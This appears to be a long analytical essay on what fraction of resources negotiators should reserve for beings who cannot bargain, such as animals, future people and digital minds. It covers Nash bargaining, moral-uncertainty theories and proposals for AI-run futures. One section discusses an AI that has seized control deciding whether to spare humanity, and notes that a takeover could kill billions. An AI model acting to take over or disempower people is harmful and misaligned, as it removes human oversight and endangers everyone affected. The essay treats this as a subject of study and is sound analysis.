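# How large a share of resources to reserve for those who cannot bargain: moral uncertainty, the veil of ignorance, precaution and round numbers

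## What is a reserved share, and who would it be for?

A reserved share is a fraction of the total resources that negotiators set aside for beings who cannot negotiate, before dividing the rest among themselves. The idea comes up whenever a few powerful parties make a decision that affects many others, such as when states divide a fishery, a generation decides how much to leave to its descendants, or the builders of an advanced AI decide what it should aim at. A bargaining party is a person, group, state or AI that can negotiate over the division and withhold something if it gets too little. A non-bargaining party is a being affected by the division that cannot negotiate, such as an animal, a person not yet born, or a digital mind without legal standing.

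It is fairly easy to agree that such beings should get some share of resources, but much harder to know whether that share should be 1% or 40%.

### How bargaining leaves some beings with nothing

Most economic thinking about fair bargains starts from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he imagined two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to gain. He idealised them as highly rational, familiar with each other's tastes, and "equal in bargaining skill". He then set conditions for a reasonable outcome. There should be no other available bargain that both would prefer. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. And if they would choose a certain bargain from a list of options, they should still choose it when other options are removed.

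Nash proved that, once it makes no difference what scale each person's satisfaction is measured on, only one rule meets these conditions. The parties should choose the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are how much each side values the agreement, and d₁ and d₂, together called the disagreement point, are what each side gets if the talks fail. Nash set both fallback values to zero for convenience, and later writers added a weighted version in which some parties count for more. Suppose North and South have 100 units to divide, value each unit equally, and get nothing without a deal. The product is largest when each gets 50. If North has a fallback worth 20, the product is largest when North gets 60 and South gets 40, so each gains 40 over its fallback.

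The Nash product has one factor for each negotiator and none for anyone else. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small goods such as a book, a ball and a pen, and a table lists what each object is worth to each of them. If one of the goods were a dog, the table would list its worth to Bill and to Jack, but not what the exchange was worth to the dog.

An absent being counts only as far as some negotiator cares about it, and even sincere concern may not get it anything. Suppose North values a unit spent on animals at 0.3 of a unit in its own hands, while South does not care about animals at all. Moving a unit to the animals takes 1 from the pair and returns 0.3, so the Nash bargain gives the animals nothing. They do better if North cares a lot about the first few units and less about later ones. If North values z units for animals at 4√z, the bargain splits 100 units into 4 for the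 animals, 44 for North and 52 for South. Beyond z = 4, North values another unit for the animals less than a unit of its own. At that point the deal is worth 96 + 8 = 104 to the pair, and the rule gives each side 52, which for North is its 44 units plus the 8 it gets from the animals' share. If North cared half as much, the animals would get 1 unit. If there were twice as many animals, or their suffering were twice as severe, they would still get 4 units unless North cared more as a result.

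In those figures, South ends up with 2 units more than if North had been indifferent, because South can demand something in return for accommodating North's concern. North would have done better to keep quiet about that concern, take 50 and give 4 away afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry reports the philosopher Susan Dimock's general worry that if bargainers' care for others enters the bargain, other parties can exploit them for it.

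Changing the bargaining rule still leaves the animals out. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from different axioms and derived a different unique solution, in which each side gets the same proportion of the most it could have hoped for, but it is still a solution for two people. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations involving threats, which helps only those who can make them.

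The same difficulty arises in contractarianism, the family of theories that derive moral rules from an agreement among self-interested people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theories require a party to be able to contribute to the joint product or at least threaten to destabilise it, which risks leaving severely disabled people, the global poor and animals outside justice. David Hume accepted a version of this in the eighteenth century. Zagorac's *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* quotes a passage in which he imagines creatures who are rational but too weak to make humans feel their resentment. He thought humanity would oblige us to give them "gentle usage", but that despite their rationality we would owe them no justice in the proper sense.

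People in laboratory experiments behave much as we would expect from the model. In a three-player bargaining game with 216 Dutch students, one player proposed a division of points, a second could accept or refuse it, and a third, the bystander, had no say. When the second player could see the whole proposal, proposers in the later rounds offered the second player about 40 points on average and the bystander about 10. When the second player could see only their own amount, the bystander's share fell towards 5, the minimum allowed. Experienced players never refused a division purely because the bystander got little.

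A trustee with a veto would in effect make the absent a bargaining party. Under the three-person version of Nash's rule, that trustee would get a third of the 100 units, but two trustees would get half. Choosing the number of trustees therefore means choosing the share, so whoever makes that choice might as well set the share openly.

### Animals, future people and digital minds

The beings a reserved share is meant for have little in common except their absence from the talks. Animals, one such group, already exist, and observers can at least roughly count them and study what they need. Vertebrates and many invertebrates are widely agreed to be sentient, meaning that they can have experiences that feel good or bad to them. But animals cannot speak for themselves or refuse to cooperate in any organised way, and people still disagree about how much weight their interests should have next to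 human interests.

Few would deny that somebody born in 2150 will have moral status, a claim to have one's interests count for one's own sake. Future people are hard to provide for because their number depends on what the bargaining parties do now, including how much they set aside. A rule that gives each future person an equal portion therefore has no fixed headcount to work from, and if a generation leaves less, there may also be fewer people with grounds to object.

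Digital minds combine both uncertainties and add a third, which is whether they can bargain. Nobody knows whether a given artificial system would be sentient and so need providing for. If one is, copying it may cost very little, and whoever owns the computers could increase the population a thousandfold in an afternoon. A digital mind may also move between the group that can bargain and the group that cannot. An AI that can withhold its labour to get better terms is a bargaining party, whatever one thinks about its inner life, while a sentient program without that power belongs with the animals.

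### Moret's argument about what an AI should aim at

With advanced AI, the division may happen without a negotiation, when designers choose the values a system will pursue. Coherent extrapolated volition, a well-known proposal Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2004, would give a superintelligent AI the goal of fulfilling what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and had longer to reflect. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the philosopher Adrià Moret objects that the standard version includes only the wishes of presently existing humans. Everyone else influences the AI's goals only to the extent that those humans would care about them after ideal reflection, which is also the position of the animals in North and South's bargain.

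Moret's main argument is an analogy. We would reject a proposal for an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of the chief executive of the laboratory that built it, or only the wishes of men. The executive might, after enough thought, come to care about everyone equally, but there is a real chance that he would not, and the people left out would bear the consequences. Moret holds that the same reasoning is a reason against leaving out sentient non-humans.

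He thinks their case is the worse one. People tend to care less about those who are unlike them, and factory farming is evidence of how far that can go. Digital minds are also easier than humans to make suffer on a huge scale, because they are easy to copy, sustaining a suffering population takes little intervention, and their distress may be hard to recognise. He therefore proposes including every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience and extrapolating its wishes along with ours.

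In defence of the human-only version, Stuart Russell has suggested that human preferences already include concern for animals, and that it may be hard to justify building a machine that cares about animals more than people do. Yudkowsky has argued that designers who included animals directly would be siding with the people who care most about them, and that the extrapolated wishes of non-humans might lead to outcomes we would not like. Moret answers the charge of partiality by pointing out that Yudkowsky would include children and people who have never heard of AI, who have no more power over the decision than animals do. This seems a fair objection, but it will persuade only those who already accept that an animal's interests can ground the same kind of claim as a person's.

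The argument supports including any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, but the analogy with the chief executive doesn't determine how much each being should receive. Deciding this by headcount is dangerous, as Moret notes. If an AI had to satisfy all the beings expected to exist after it acts, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with simple wishes and then satisfy those wishes. He proposes avoiding this by letting only the beings that exist at a given moment shape the next action, so that they control who joins them.

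Moret also acknowledges that his proposal might be the wrong one to attempt in practice. If some decision-makers strongly prefer the human-only version, pressing for full inclusion could provoke a backlash that leaves non-humans worse off. A botched attempt to value digital minds could also result in a great many of them whose suffering we misjudge. A reserved share is less demanding, since nobody has to work out what a squirrel would want on ideal reflection, and the bargaining parties know in advance exactly what they are giving up. But someone has to decide how large the share should be and spend it well on the squirrel's behalf.

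A softer alternative is to set no fixed share. Tse, Moret, Ziesche and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, argue that we should prevent harm to animals when doing so does not involve significant costs. In their 2026 reply to critics, according to the summary on PhilPeople, they explain that they asked only for "basic" alignment with animal welfare in language models for pragmatic reasons, and that they see no reason in principle to stop there. This is sensible as a first demand, but as a way of dividing resources it lets whoever gives up the resources judge which costs are significant. A fixed fraction would take that judgement away from them, and writers on AI have proposed several.

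### The council case

The council case is a single invented example for comparing the ways of choosing the fraction. None of its figures come from measurements.

A council of bargaining parties has to divide 100 units of a resource, such as money, land or computing power. The decision also affects an equal number of beings who cannot bargain. If these beings matter, a unit spent on them produces four times as much welfare as a unit spent on the bargaining parties. The council is unsure whether they matter. It has 80% credence (degree of belief) in View A, on which only the bargaining parties count, and 20% in View B, on which everyone counts equally.

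If the members bargain only for themselves, the non-bargaining beings receive nothing, even with the 20% credence. Credence in a moral view is a belief about what is right, and it affects a Nash bargain only if a negotiator wants to act on it.

The example is simpler than any real case. It assumes equal numbers, but animals already far outnumber humans, and digital minds might one day outnumber both. View A is harsher than most people's opinions, because it gives no weight even to the council's own great-grandchildren. The example also doesn't specify whether the ninetieth unit does as much good as the first, which greatly affects the results of some methods and has no effect on others.

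### Four tests of arbitrariness

People may call a number arbitrary because of quite different faults, and a method can avoid one of them but have another to a serious degree. Nash's rule is a convenient example to test for these faults.

A small change in an input should not drastically change the reserved share. If the council's credence in View B rose from 20% to 21%, it would be unremarkable for the share to grow by a unit or so. If the share jumped from nothing to everything, it would depend on a one-point difference that nobody can defend. Nash's rule responds gradually to changes in fallbacks, since one more unit of fallback for North means half a unit more in the deal, but it can respond abruptly to changes in concern for others. If North and South each value every unit for animals at 0.49 of a unit for themselves, the animals get nothing, and at 0.51 they get all 100.

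**Does it depend on how someone counts theories or beings?** View B could count as one theory or several, depending on how finely a philosopher distinguishes versions of "everyone counts". A thousand identical copies of a digital mind could count as a thousand claimants or one. Nash's rule also depends on the count. If South sends two delegations, each with its own veto, an equal three-way split gives South two-thirds.

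**Does it rest on a constant that nobody can justify?** Some methods need a figure for how many chickens equal a human, or for how cautious a reasonable person should be. A flat 10% does perfectly on sensitivity and counting because it has no inputs to vary and nothing to count, but the choice of 10 still needs a justification. Nash's closest equivalent is his assumption that bargainers are equally skilled, which he at least states openly.

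When two bargaining rules give different answers, as Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's sometimes do, each side has a motive to argue for the rule that gives it more. Two negotiators' motives oppose each other and may partly cancel. When negotiators set a reserved share for people who are absent, they mostly have the same motive to reserve less, since they keep whatever the absent do not get.

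## What sizes have been proposed for futures run by advanced AI?

Most writers who have proposed a specific reserved share for a future run by AI would reserve it for humans. If AI systems do nearly all the work and hold nearly all the power, humans have little to withhold, which puts them in roughly the same position as the animals in North and South's bargain. The proposed shares range from a tenth of everything to a single star system.

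### Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01% for humans

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) begin with beings they call super-beneficiaries, which are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish these from super-patients, beings whose interests count for more than a human's because their moral status is higher. Whether anything could have higher moral status than a human is controversial, so Shulman and Bostrom rest most of their case on super-beneficiaries.

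They describe many ways a digital mind might become one. Besides being easy to copy, digital minds may need little energy to run. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is the paper's hypothetical, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than humans, and so have that many times as much experience in a calendar year. Their designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures, or give them wishes that are trivial to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Some of these routes matter only on particular theories of well-being (satisfying an easy wish is no benefit if only pleasure counts), but there are enough of them that most popular theories allow at least one.

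A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, would give such beings everything and let humanity perish once it stopped being useful. More ordinary principles also cause trouble. If governments paid an equal basic income to every human and digital mind, then as the digital population grew, the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. Under one person, one vote, the digital majority would also control the tax system.

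Shulman and Bostrom then compare three policies. Policy A gives humans 100% of resources, policy B gives super-beneficiaries 100%, and policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian prefers B but considers C about 99.99% as good. An ordinary human prefers A, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may be at least 90% as good by that standard too, because digital minds would make the world so much richer that a ten-thousandth of its wealth would still be enormous. A society unsure which side will win, or which side is right, therefore has reason to make C more likely and both A and B less likely.

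The 0.01% figure is an illustration, and the paper doesn't derive it. It is small enough that a utilitarian would hardly notice it and, if the assumption about future wealth holds, large enough for humans to live extremely well.

### How steeply returns have to diminish

The claim that humans would get 90% of the value from 0.01% of the resources requires more than ordinary diminishing returns. If value to humans were proportional to resources, policy C would be worth 0.01% as much to them as policy A. If value grew with the square root of resources, which is a fairly strong diminishing return, C would still be worth only 1% as much as A.

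Logarithmic value, where every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount, comes much closer. Under C humans have a ten-thousandth of what they would have under A, so they miss four tenfold steps. If A would put them n steps above where they are today, then

value of C ÷ value of A = (n − 4) ÷ n

and reaching 90% takes n = 40. The Sun gives off about 2 × 10¹³ times as much power as humanity now uses, and a civilisation that set out soon might reach something like 20 billion galaxies. Very roughly, that puts all the reachable starlight 34 steps above present consumption, so C would be worth 88% of A, close to the paper's figure. If only the Solar System were available, n would be about 13 and C would be worth about 70%.

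This calculation treats today's standard of living as worth zero, which puts C at a disadvantage. People who think a good human life already contains much of what wealth can buy would rate C higher. If human welfare has a ceiling that 0.01% is enough to reach, they would lose nothing by accepting C.

No such assumption is necessary for the super-beneficiaries. They give up one part in ten thousand of the resources and, unless their returns increase with scale, no more than one part in ten thousand of the value. The compromise depends on giving the small share to the party whose returns diminish steeply. If humans took 99.99% and left 0.01% to the super-beneficiaries, a utilitarian would see little improvement on policy A.

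A reserved share can be too small to make much difference. Suppose, using the council's figures, that the bargaining parties keep 99.99 of the 100 units, give 0.01 to the beings who cannot bargain, and every unit does as much good as the one before. On View A, where only the bargaining parties count, this is almost perfect. On View B, where everyone counts equally, it produces 99.99 + 4 × 0.01 = 100.03 units of welfare. That is about a quarter of the 400 units that giving everything to the other beings would produce, and almost the same as the 100 units from reserving nothing.

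A fixed number of hens can use only so much land, so a small share for animals could satisfy people who care about the hens now alive, but it would not satisfy people who want as many happy hens as possible.

Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays led by the philosopher William MacAskill, discusses more broadly how groups with different values might divide the future. Compromise is easy when one group mostly cares about the Earth and its neighbourhood and another cares about the total amount of good anywhere, because the first can have the Milky Way and the second the rest. It is harder when both want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes. MacAskill also worries that a group could extract a great deal from others by threatening to create something they find terrible. Setting aside a share doesn't prevent this. Shulman and Bostrom would add measures against the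 mass production of extremely bad lives. Humans could support these measures without giving up much, because they do not need such lives to thrive.

Shulman and Bostrom think it is harder to stop humans or digital minds from trampling the other later than to describe a future that is good for both. Humans with 0.01% of resources would be outnumbered and outpaced by the minds that had promised to leave them alone. One possibility, they suggest, is to create a large majority of flourishing digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. Societies already protect some groups at considerable expense, and the paper's examples include disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But designing minds to be content with a division made in someone else's favour raises its own ethical problem.

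Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that consent cannot reliably protect AIs whose makers engineered them to give it. They also suggest that society may owe AIs compensation, though they give no figure. Misaligned systems (those whose goals differ from what their makers intended) might deserve it for the restrictions placed on them for public safety, and successfully aligned ones for the benefits they brought. Keeping copies of early systems would allow people to compensate them later, once the danger had passed.

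### A trillionth of an AI's resources

The smallest fraction in regular use comes from an argument about whether an AI that had taken control would leave humans alive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debated this in comments on the forum LessWrong in 2023.

Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity than by working around it. If so, caring enough about weaker beings to give them a trillionth of its resources could be enough for an AI to spare humans. He thought that much concern quite plausible, because people care a little about cows getting what the cows actually want, even though cows have no power over them. He did not find this very reassuring, and still thought an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people, for instance in a struggle for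 control.

Soares replied that the form of caring matters as much as the amount. He doubted that even humans care about weaker beings in the way Christiano's argument requires. If five dollars could satisfy the preferences of all fish, he might pay it, but he would rather spend the money on helping the fish grow into creatures that understand friendship. He would consider that kind, though the fish have not asked for it. An AI might likewise spend its trillionth on something that involves humans but that humans would not choose, much as some dog breeders, though fond of dogs, have produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

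The reply seems right about what a share is worth. A trillionth of the reachable universe would contain about two billion stars, if each of the 20 billion galaxies has around 100 billion, but all of them would be worthless to people whom the AI had bred into something like pugs. The reply is a weaker reason to expect that an AI would have no useful concern for humans at all. Even if most ways of caring about humans might go badly, an AI could still have one of the others, particularly if it learned its values from human writing. The two men disagree about how likely that is, and neither has a good way to measure it.

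A more concrete proposal would leave humans one star system, presumably their own. It has a natural boundary, and the beings living there would need to trust an AI only to stay out, not to use resources on their behalf. This share is also about two billion times smaller than a trillionth. Reserving only the sunlight that reaches Earth would take even less, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.

Yudkowsky objected in a 2024 essay that being able to spare something is no reason to give it away. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who asks. This is a good reply to anyone who argues only that the share is small. But Christiano's argument also depends on the AI caring slightly, and many rich people do give away much more than $77.

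### What *AI 2040* does with the galaxies

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes the course the group recommends to governments, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover who owns the rest of the universe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the group moved this material out of the main text because it feared that talk of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

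In the *AI 2040* plan, humans are the owners. A commenter in the Alignment Forum's discussion of the plan describes it as giving everyone a ticket worth, on average, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies. People may sell their tickets, though the supplement considers a waiting period first. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a reply on LessWrong, describes two further allocations. The epilogue would give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically, which the reply treats as an attempt to correct for wealth deciding who gets the rest. The supplement raises the idea of releasing resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

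The stages do more for those who cannot bargain than the prize for altruists does. They hold back 90% from the present generation so that people not yet born, and perhaps digital minds that have legal standing by then, can argue for a part of it. MacAskill's series similarly recommends explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. But the stages don't guarantee the newcomers anything, since whoever has power when a stage arrives could take that stage's share too.

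Neither the LessWrong reply nor the Alignment Forum discussion mentions a share for animals or AIs. The protections they discuss are rules, chiefly bans on slavery and torture. According to the supplement, advanced AI might have to work out exactly what such bans cover, and one problem is defining a negative experience. A ban on torture could matter more than any percentage to an animal or a digital mind in somebody's private galaxy, but the owner could still decide whether that creature exists and on what terms. One commenter imagines owners keeping their tickets so that new life in their part of the universe would worship them, which need not break either ban.

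### Would tradable claims make inequality permanent?

The LessWrong reply objects mainly to the sale of tickets. If people are allowed to trade claims on space for assets on Earth, it argues, those who were rich when advanced AI arrived will buy out those who were poor, and there may never be another chance to reduce the inequality. The reply compares this with Russia's voucher privatisation after the Soviet collapse. Ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had gained control.

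A defender might say that somebody with one galaxy is hardly poor. According to the reply, though, more resources can mean a longer life. Extra floor space in a mansion soon stops being worth much, but a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long.

If this is correct, it also undermines Shulman and Bostrom's 90%. If the value of a human future is proportional to the years people live, and those years are proportional to resources, then 0.01% of the resources produces about 0.01% of the value. Many people would probably not see their own lives this way. Few would swap a guaranteed million years for a 1% chance of two hundred million, which suggests that each additional year is worth less to the person deciding, as each additional mansion is. The complaint is stronger if it is about fairness between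 people. Someone can reasonably resent dying early because of how much money their grandparents had in 2040, even if they would not have gambled for the extra time.

Another commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that so many people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to tempt more than a small minority. But a shortage of money relative to galaxies could equally make galaxies cheap, as it did with vouchers in Russia, and people who urgently need cash would still have a reason to sell.

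The reply offers two remedies, with the caveat that they took only a few minutes to think of. The first is to forbid the transfer of shares, including long leases and their use as collateral, much as the law forbids the sale of organs. The second is to allocate only the first thousand light years now and each further shell of space later, through some contest or civic process. A commenter pointed out that people could win later rounds by cloning themselves. Counting all clones of a person as one claimant might stop that, but it would not deal with people who raise large numbers of loyal descendants.

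The reply also argues that the 10% for altruists is unlikely to work, because people who fear ending up in a permanent underclass will try to get rich before the division rather than rely on winning a prize for goodness. Any official test of altruism would also reward people who learned to pass it. These seem to be serious problems for a scheme meant to change behaviour before the division. They would matter less if the 10% went to beings who cannot adjust their behaviour to qualify for it, such as animals.

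### Would anyone honour the claims?

A more basic objection is that property rights may no longer exist by the time anyone reaches a galaxy. Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) attacks the belief that people will one day be able to exchange shares in an AI company for moons and galaxies, and blames it on a failure to imagine how different the future could be. *Dos Capital* asks why anyone should expect private property to survive on that scale when its long-term survival on Earth is uncertain. The essay also notes that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will be the best investors and end up with all of it.

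In a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, one reader defended planning for property. The commenter argued that if AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything and the plan makes no difference. If AI is aligned with what is morally good, it may redistribute everything regardless of who held the shares. But companies currently train their systems to follow a specification, and an AI that faithfully followed its company's specification might well respect existing ownership. The commenter considers this a strong possibility, and the initial division matters most in this case.

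Distance makes enforcement harder still. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so no central government could punish the crime soon enough to deter it. One possible answer, which gives the paper its title, is to send a superintelligent guard with every spacecraft. Beings who cannot defend themselves would depend entirely on that guard to protect their reserved share, whereas a human owner with a loyal AI might at least resist. This is one reason to prefer a smaller share close to home, where others can see whether it is being respected, over a larger, distant one that would be hard to enforce.

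### From a tenth to a single star

The proposals are easier to compare as fractions of the same total. The table assumes a total of 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, so its last column is only a rough guide.

| Proposal | Who receives the share | Fraction | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, describing the epilogue | People who behaved altruistically | 10⁻¹ | 2 billion galaxies |
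| Shulman and Bostrom, policy C | Humans | 10⁻⁴ | 2 million galaxies |
| Christiano's trillionth | Weaker beings, including humans | 10⁻¹² | 2 billion stars |
| One star system | Humans | 5 × 10⁻²² | 1 star |

The fractions span about twenty powers of ten, partly because they were proposed for different purposes. Christiano was estimating how little an AI would have to care about humans for them to survive, and he was not recommending that they settle for that amount. The 10% has to be large enough to motivate people who could otherwise spend their time getting rich. It may also have been chosen because it is a familiar figure, since people settle on tenths for reasons that have little to do with how to divide galaxies.

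The other reason is that material need hardly limits the choice. Even the one-star share would give each of the eight billion people now alive about 20 trillion times the power that an average person uses today. As long as the recipients are a fixed group with human needs, a negotiator could make that share ten billion times larger or smaller without leaving anyone hungry. But the number of digital minds isn't fixed, so a share ten times larger could support ten times as many of them.

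## What share follows from dividing resources by credence in moral theories?

The fractions proposed for galaxies and stars do not depend on how confident anyone is that the recipients matter. The simplest way to include that confidence is to use credence-weighted shares, which give each moral view a fraction of the resources equal to the credence in it. If the council has 20% credence in View B, on which everyone counts equally, it would spend 20 of its 100 units according to View B and the other 80 according to View A, under which they go to the bargaining parties.

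Some large donors already do something similar. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give the example of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker handling the billions of dollars that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna promised to give away. Under a policy it called worldview diversification, it spread its credence over several worldviews, each combining moral and factual beliefs, and gave some resources to each. Kaczmarek and colleagues find the stated rationale somewhat imprecise. The policy is a good precedent for dividing a budget among worldviews, but a weaker one for setting each share equal to the credence in that worldview.

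### The Property Rights Theory

The philosopher Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* starts with an investment banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a moral theory on which global health charities are the best place to give, and 40% in one on which it is better to help future generations by fighting climate change. The theories have the same implications about everything else. Lloyd thinks she should give 60% of the money to global health and 40% to future generations, and he calls this answer Proportionality.

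His Property Rights Theory explains the answer with an imaginary market. Each moral theory has an agent who is certain that it is true. The agent starts with a fraction of the banker's resources equal to the banker's credence in that theory. Agents can spend their resources in any way the banker could, and they can trade or sign contracts with each other. The banker ought to do whatever the agents collectively do after making all their deals. Here neither agent has anything the other wants, so they spend their 60% and 40% without trading.

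Agents trade when they want different things. Another of Lloyd's characters, Kathleen, has to choose both a career and where to donate. Suppose one of her theories puts most value on people like her doing climate research, and the other on donations to global health. The global health agent can trade some of its share of her working hours for the climate agent's share of her money. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research than her credence alone would justify, and all her donations go to global health.

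Lloyd borrows from economics because moral uncertainty about resources is partly a problem of scarcity. With unlimited money, the banker could give both causes everything they could use. Lloyd's theory is therefore well suited to questions about reserved shares. But resources need owners before trading can start, and it isn't obvious that a moral theory with a 20% chance of being right should be assigned 20% of the resources. For example, a court that thought a claimant 20% likely to own a house would not normally award her a fifth of it.

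The case for proportional ownership relies heavily on intuitions about examples like the banker's. Lloyd considers whether these intuitions reflect a bias. Investors whose provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, and investors offered the reverse often put four-fifths into stocks, which looks irrational. He replies that his intuition about the banker survives reflection much better than any intuition he has about splitting money between investments. Readers who don't share it have less reason to accept the starting shares, though they might still like how the theory handles trade.

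### Bargaining from a proportional starting point

Kaczmarek and colleagues call their version the Moral Marketplace Theory. They developed it from Plant's proposal, in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), that representatives of moral theories should bargain using resources allotted by credence. They argue that splitting donations in proportion to credence is widespread and intuitively attractive, but that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it. Following the most credible theory, or choosing the option most likely to be best, would send all the banker's money to global health. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, the value of an option averaged across theories with credences as weights, would produce a proportional split only by coincidence.

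In the Moral Marketplace Theory, representatives sign a contract only if each prefers the result to spending its own portion separately. If several contracts meet this condition, the theory chooses among them by Nash's rule, with the proportional split as the outcome if the representatives sign none.

A case called Procreation shows why contracts are needed. Jane is giving away her savings and has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two gifts cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories, though they are not the best option on either. Kaczmarek and colleagues let f, c and m be the fractions spent on fertility, contraception and malaria, and value the outcome at 10f − 10c +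 3m for the utilitarian and −10f + 10c + 3m for the anti-natalist. The even split is worth 0 to each, while spending everything on nets, which is the Nash bargain, is worth 3 to each.

The council could waste resources in the same way. If View A's agent paid for more factory farms while View B's agent paid to close them, much of the spending would cancel out, and both agents might prefer that neither spent money this way. A contract between them could therefore change how much reaches the animals without making either agent worse off by its own standards.

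Some versions of View A might permit the council to favour its own members without requiring it to. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a man deciding between saving for a car and giving to charity, whose commonsense morality permits either. They conclude that he may either give away only the fraction matching his credence in a more demanding theory or give everything. On a permissive View A, the council could likewise reserve 20 units, or go up to the 50 that View B recommends. The method then sets a minimum, and the council may choose to reserve more.

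Proportional division also requires a resource that can be divided. If the council had a single island that only one side could use, Lloyd would give View B's agent a 20% chance of deciding how to use it. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider both this lottery and a version in which the council simply takes whichever option is most likely to win it, so the non-bargaining beings get nothing. They don't choose between the two, and they say they disagree among themselves about how plausible lotteries are. If the council had a hundred small islands and held a separate draw for each, View B would usually get about twenty.

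### When does weighted bargaining give the same answer?

A possible independent argument for proportional shares comes from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They treat moral theories as the negotiators in a Nash bargain and raise each theory's gain to the power of its credence before multiplying. Taking logarithms, which doesn't affect which division wins, the rule for two theories is to maximise

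c₁ ln(u₁ − d₁) + c₂ ln(u₂ − d₂)

Here c is the credence in a theory, u is the value that theory gives to the agreement, and d is the value it gives to the fallback.

Suppose each theory values only its own cause, values every unit equally, and gets nothing if the talks fail. Each theory's gain is then its share of the resources, x, and a small increase in that share raises the sum at a rate of c/x, where c is the theory's credence. At the best division, moving a small amount from one theory to the other does not change the sum, so c₁/x₁ equals c₂/x₂. Since the shares add up to 1, each share equals the theory's credence, and the council reserves 20 units.

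Diminishing returns change the result. Let a theory's value from a share be xᵃ, where a = 1 means that every unit is worth the same and a = ½ is the square root. Because ln(xᵃ) = a ln(x), the exponent simply multiplies the credence:

x₁ = c₁a₁ ÷ (c₁a₁ + c₂a₂)

If View A has square-root returns and View B has linear returns, View A's weight is 0.8 × ½ = 0.4 and View B's is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. View B then gets 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 33%, despite having 20% of the credence. If View B has the square-root returns instead, it gets 11%. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise depended on human returns diminishing very steeply. With an exponent of 0.1 for View A, the formula would reserve 71% for the others.

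The formula gives this result whatever makes returns diminish, but whether the result is attractive depends on the cause. In Nash's theory, the shape of the curve represents attitudes to gambling, and an agent with square-root returns would accept 25 units for certain instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing. Lloyd sees no reason to give a theory less because it is more cautious about gambles, and this seems right. But if returns diminish because the bargaining parties have more than they can use, giving more to the others seems sensible.

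The division also depends on what happens if the theories reach no agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. They mention several possible fallbacks without settling on one, including the worst available outcome for each theory, which here means receiving nothing, and a lottery in which each theory's chance of determining the outcome equals its credence. The table below gives the number of units the council would reserve, assuming each view assigns value only to its own side of the division.

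| If there is no agreement | Every unit worth the same to both views | Square-root returns for View A only | Square-root returns for View B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both views get nothing | 20 | 33 | 11 |
| A lottery decides, with credences as the odds | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Each view keeps its proportional split | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The bottom row uses the fallback in the Moral Marketplace Theory. The result is always 20, because neither view can gain from a different split without the other losing. This won't reassure someone who doubts that credence should determine ownership, because the calculation starts from 20. The methods in the other two rows derive 20 from something else, but only when every unit is worth the same to both views.

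Lloyd shows that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's approach supports proportional splitting with either of these fallbacks if values are linear. It would therefore be more accurate to say that existing theories support it only under special conditions than that none supports it.

### Ten units or twenty?

So far View B's agent has spent all its resources on the non-bargaining beings, but a view on which everyone counts equally might not recommend that. Suppose it recommends equal resources per head. If there are equal numbers on each side, the ideal split under View B is 50 units for each side, but View B's agent has only 20 to spend.

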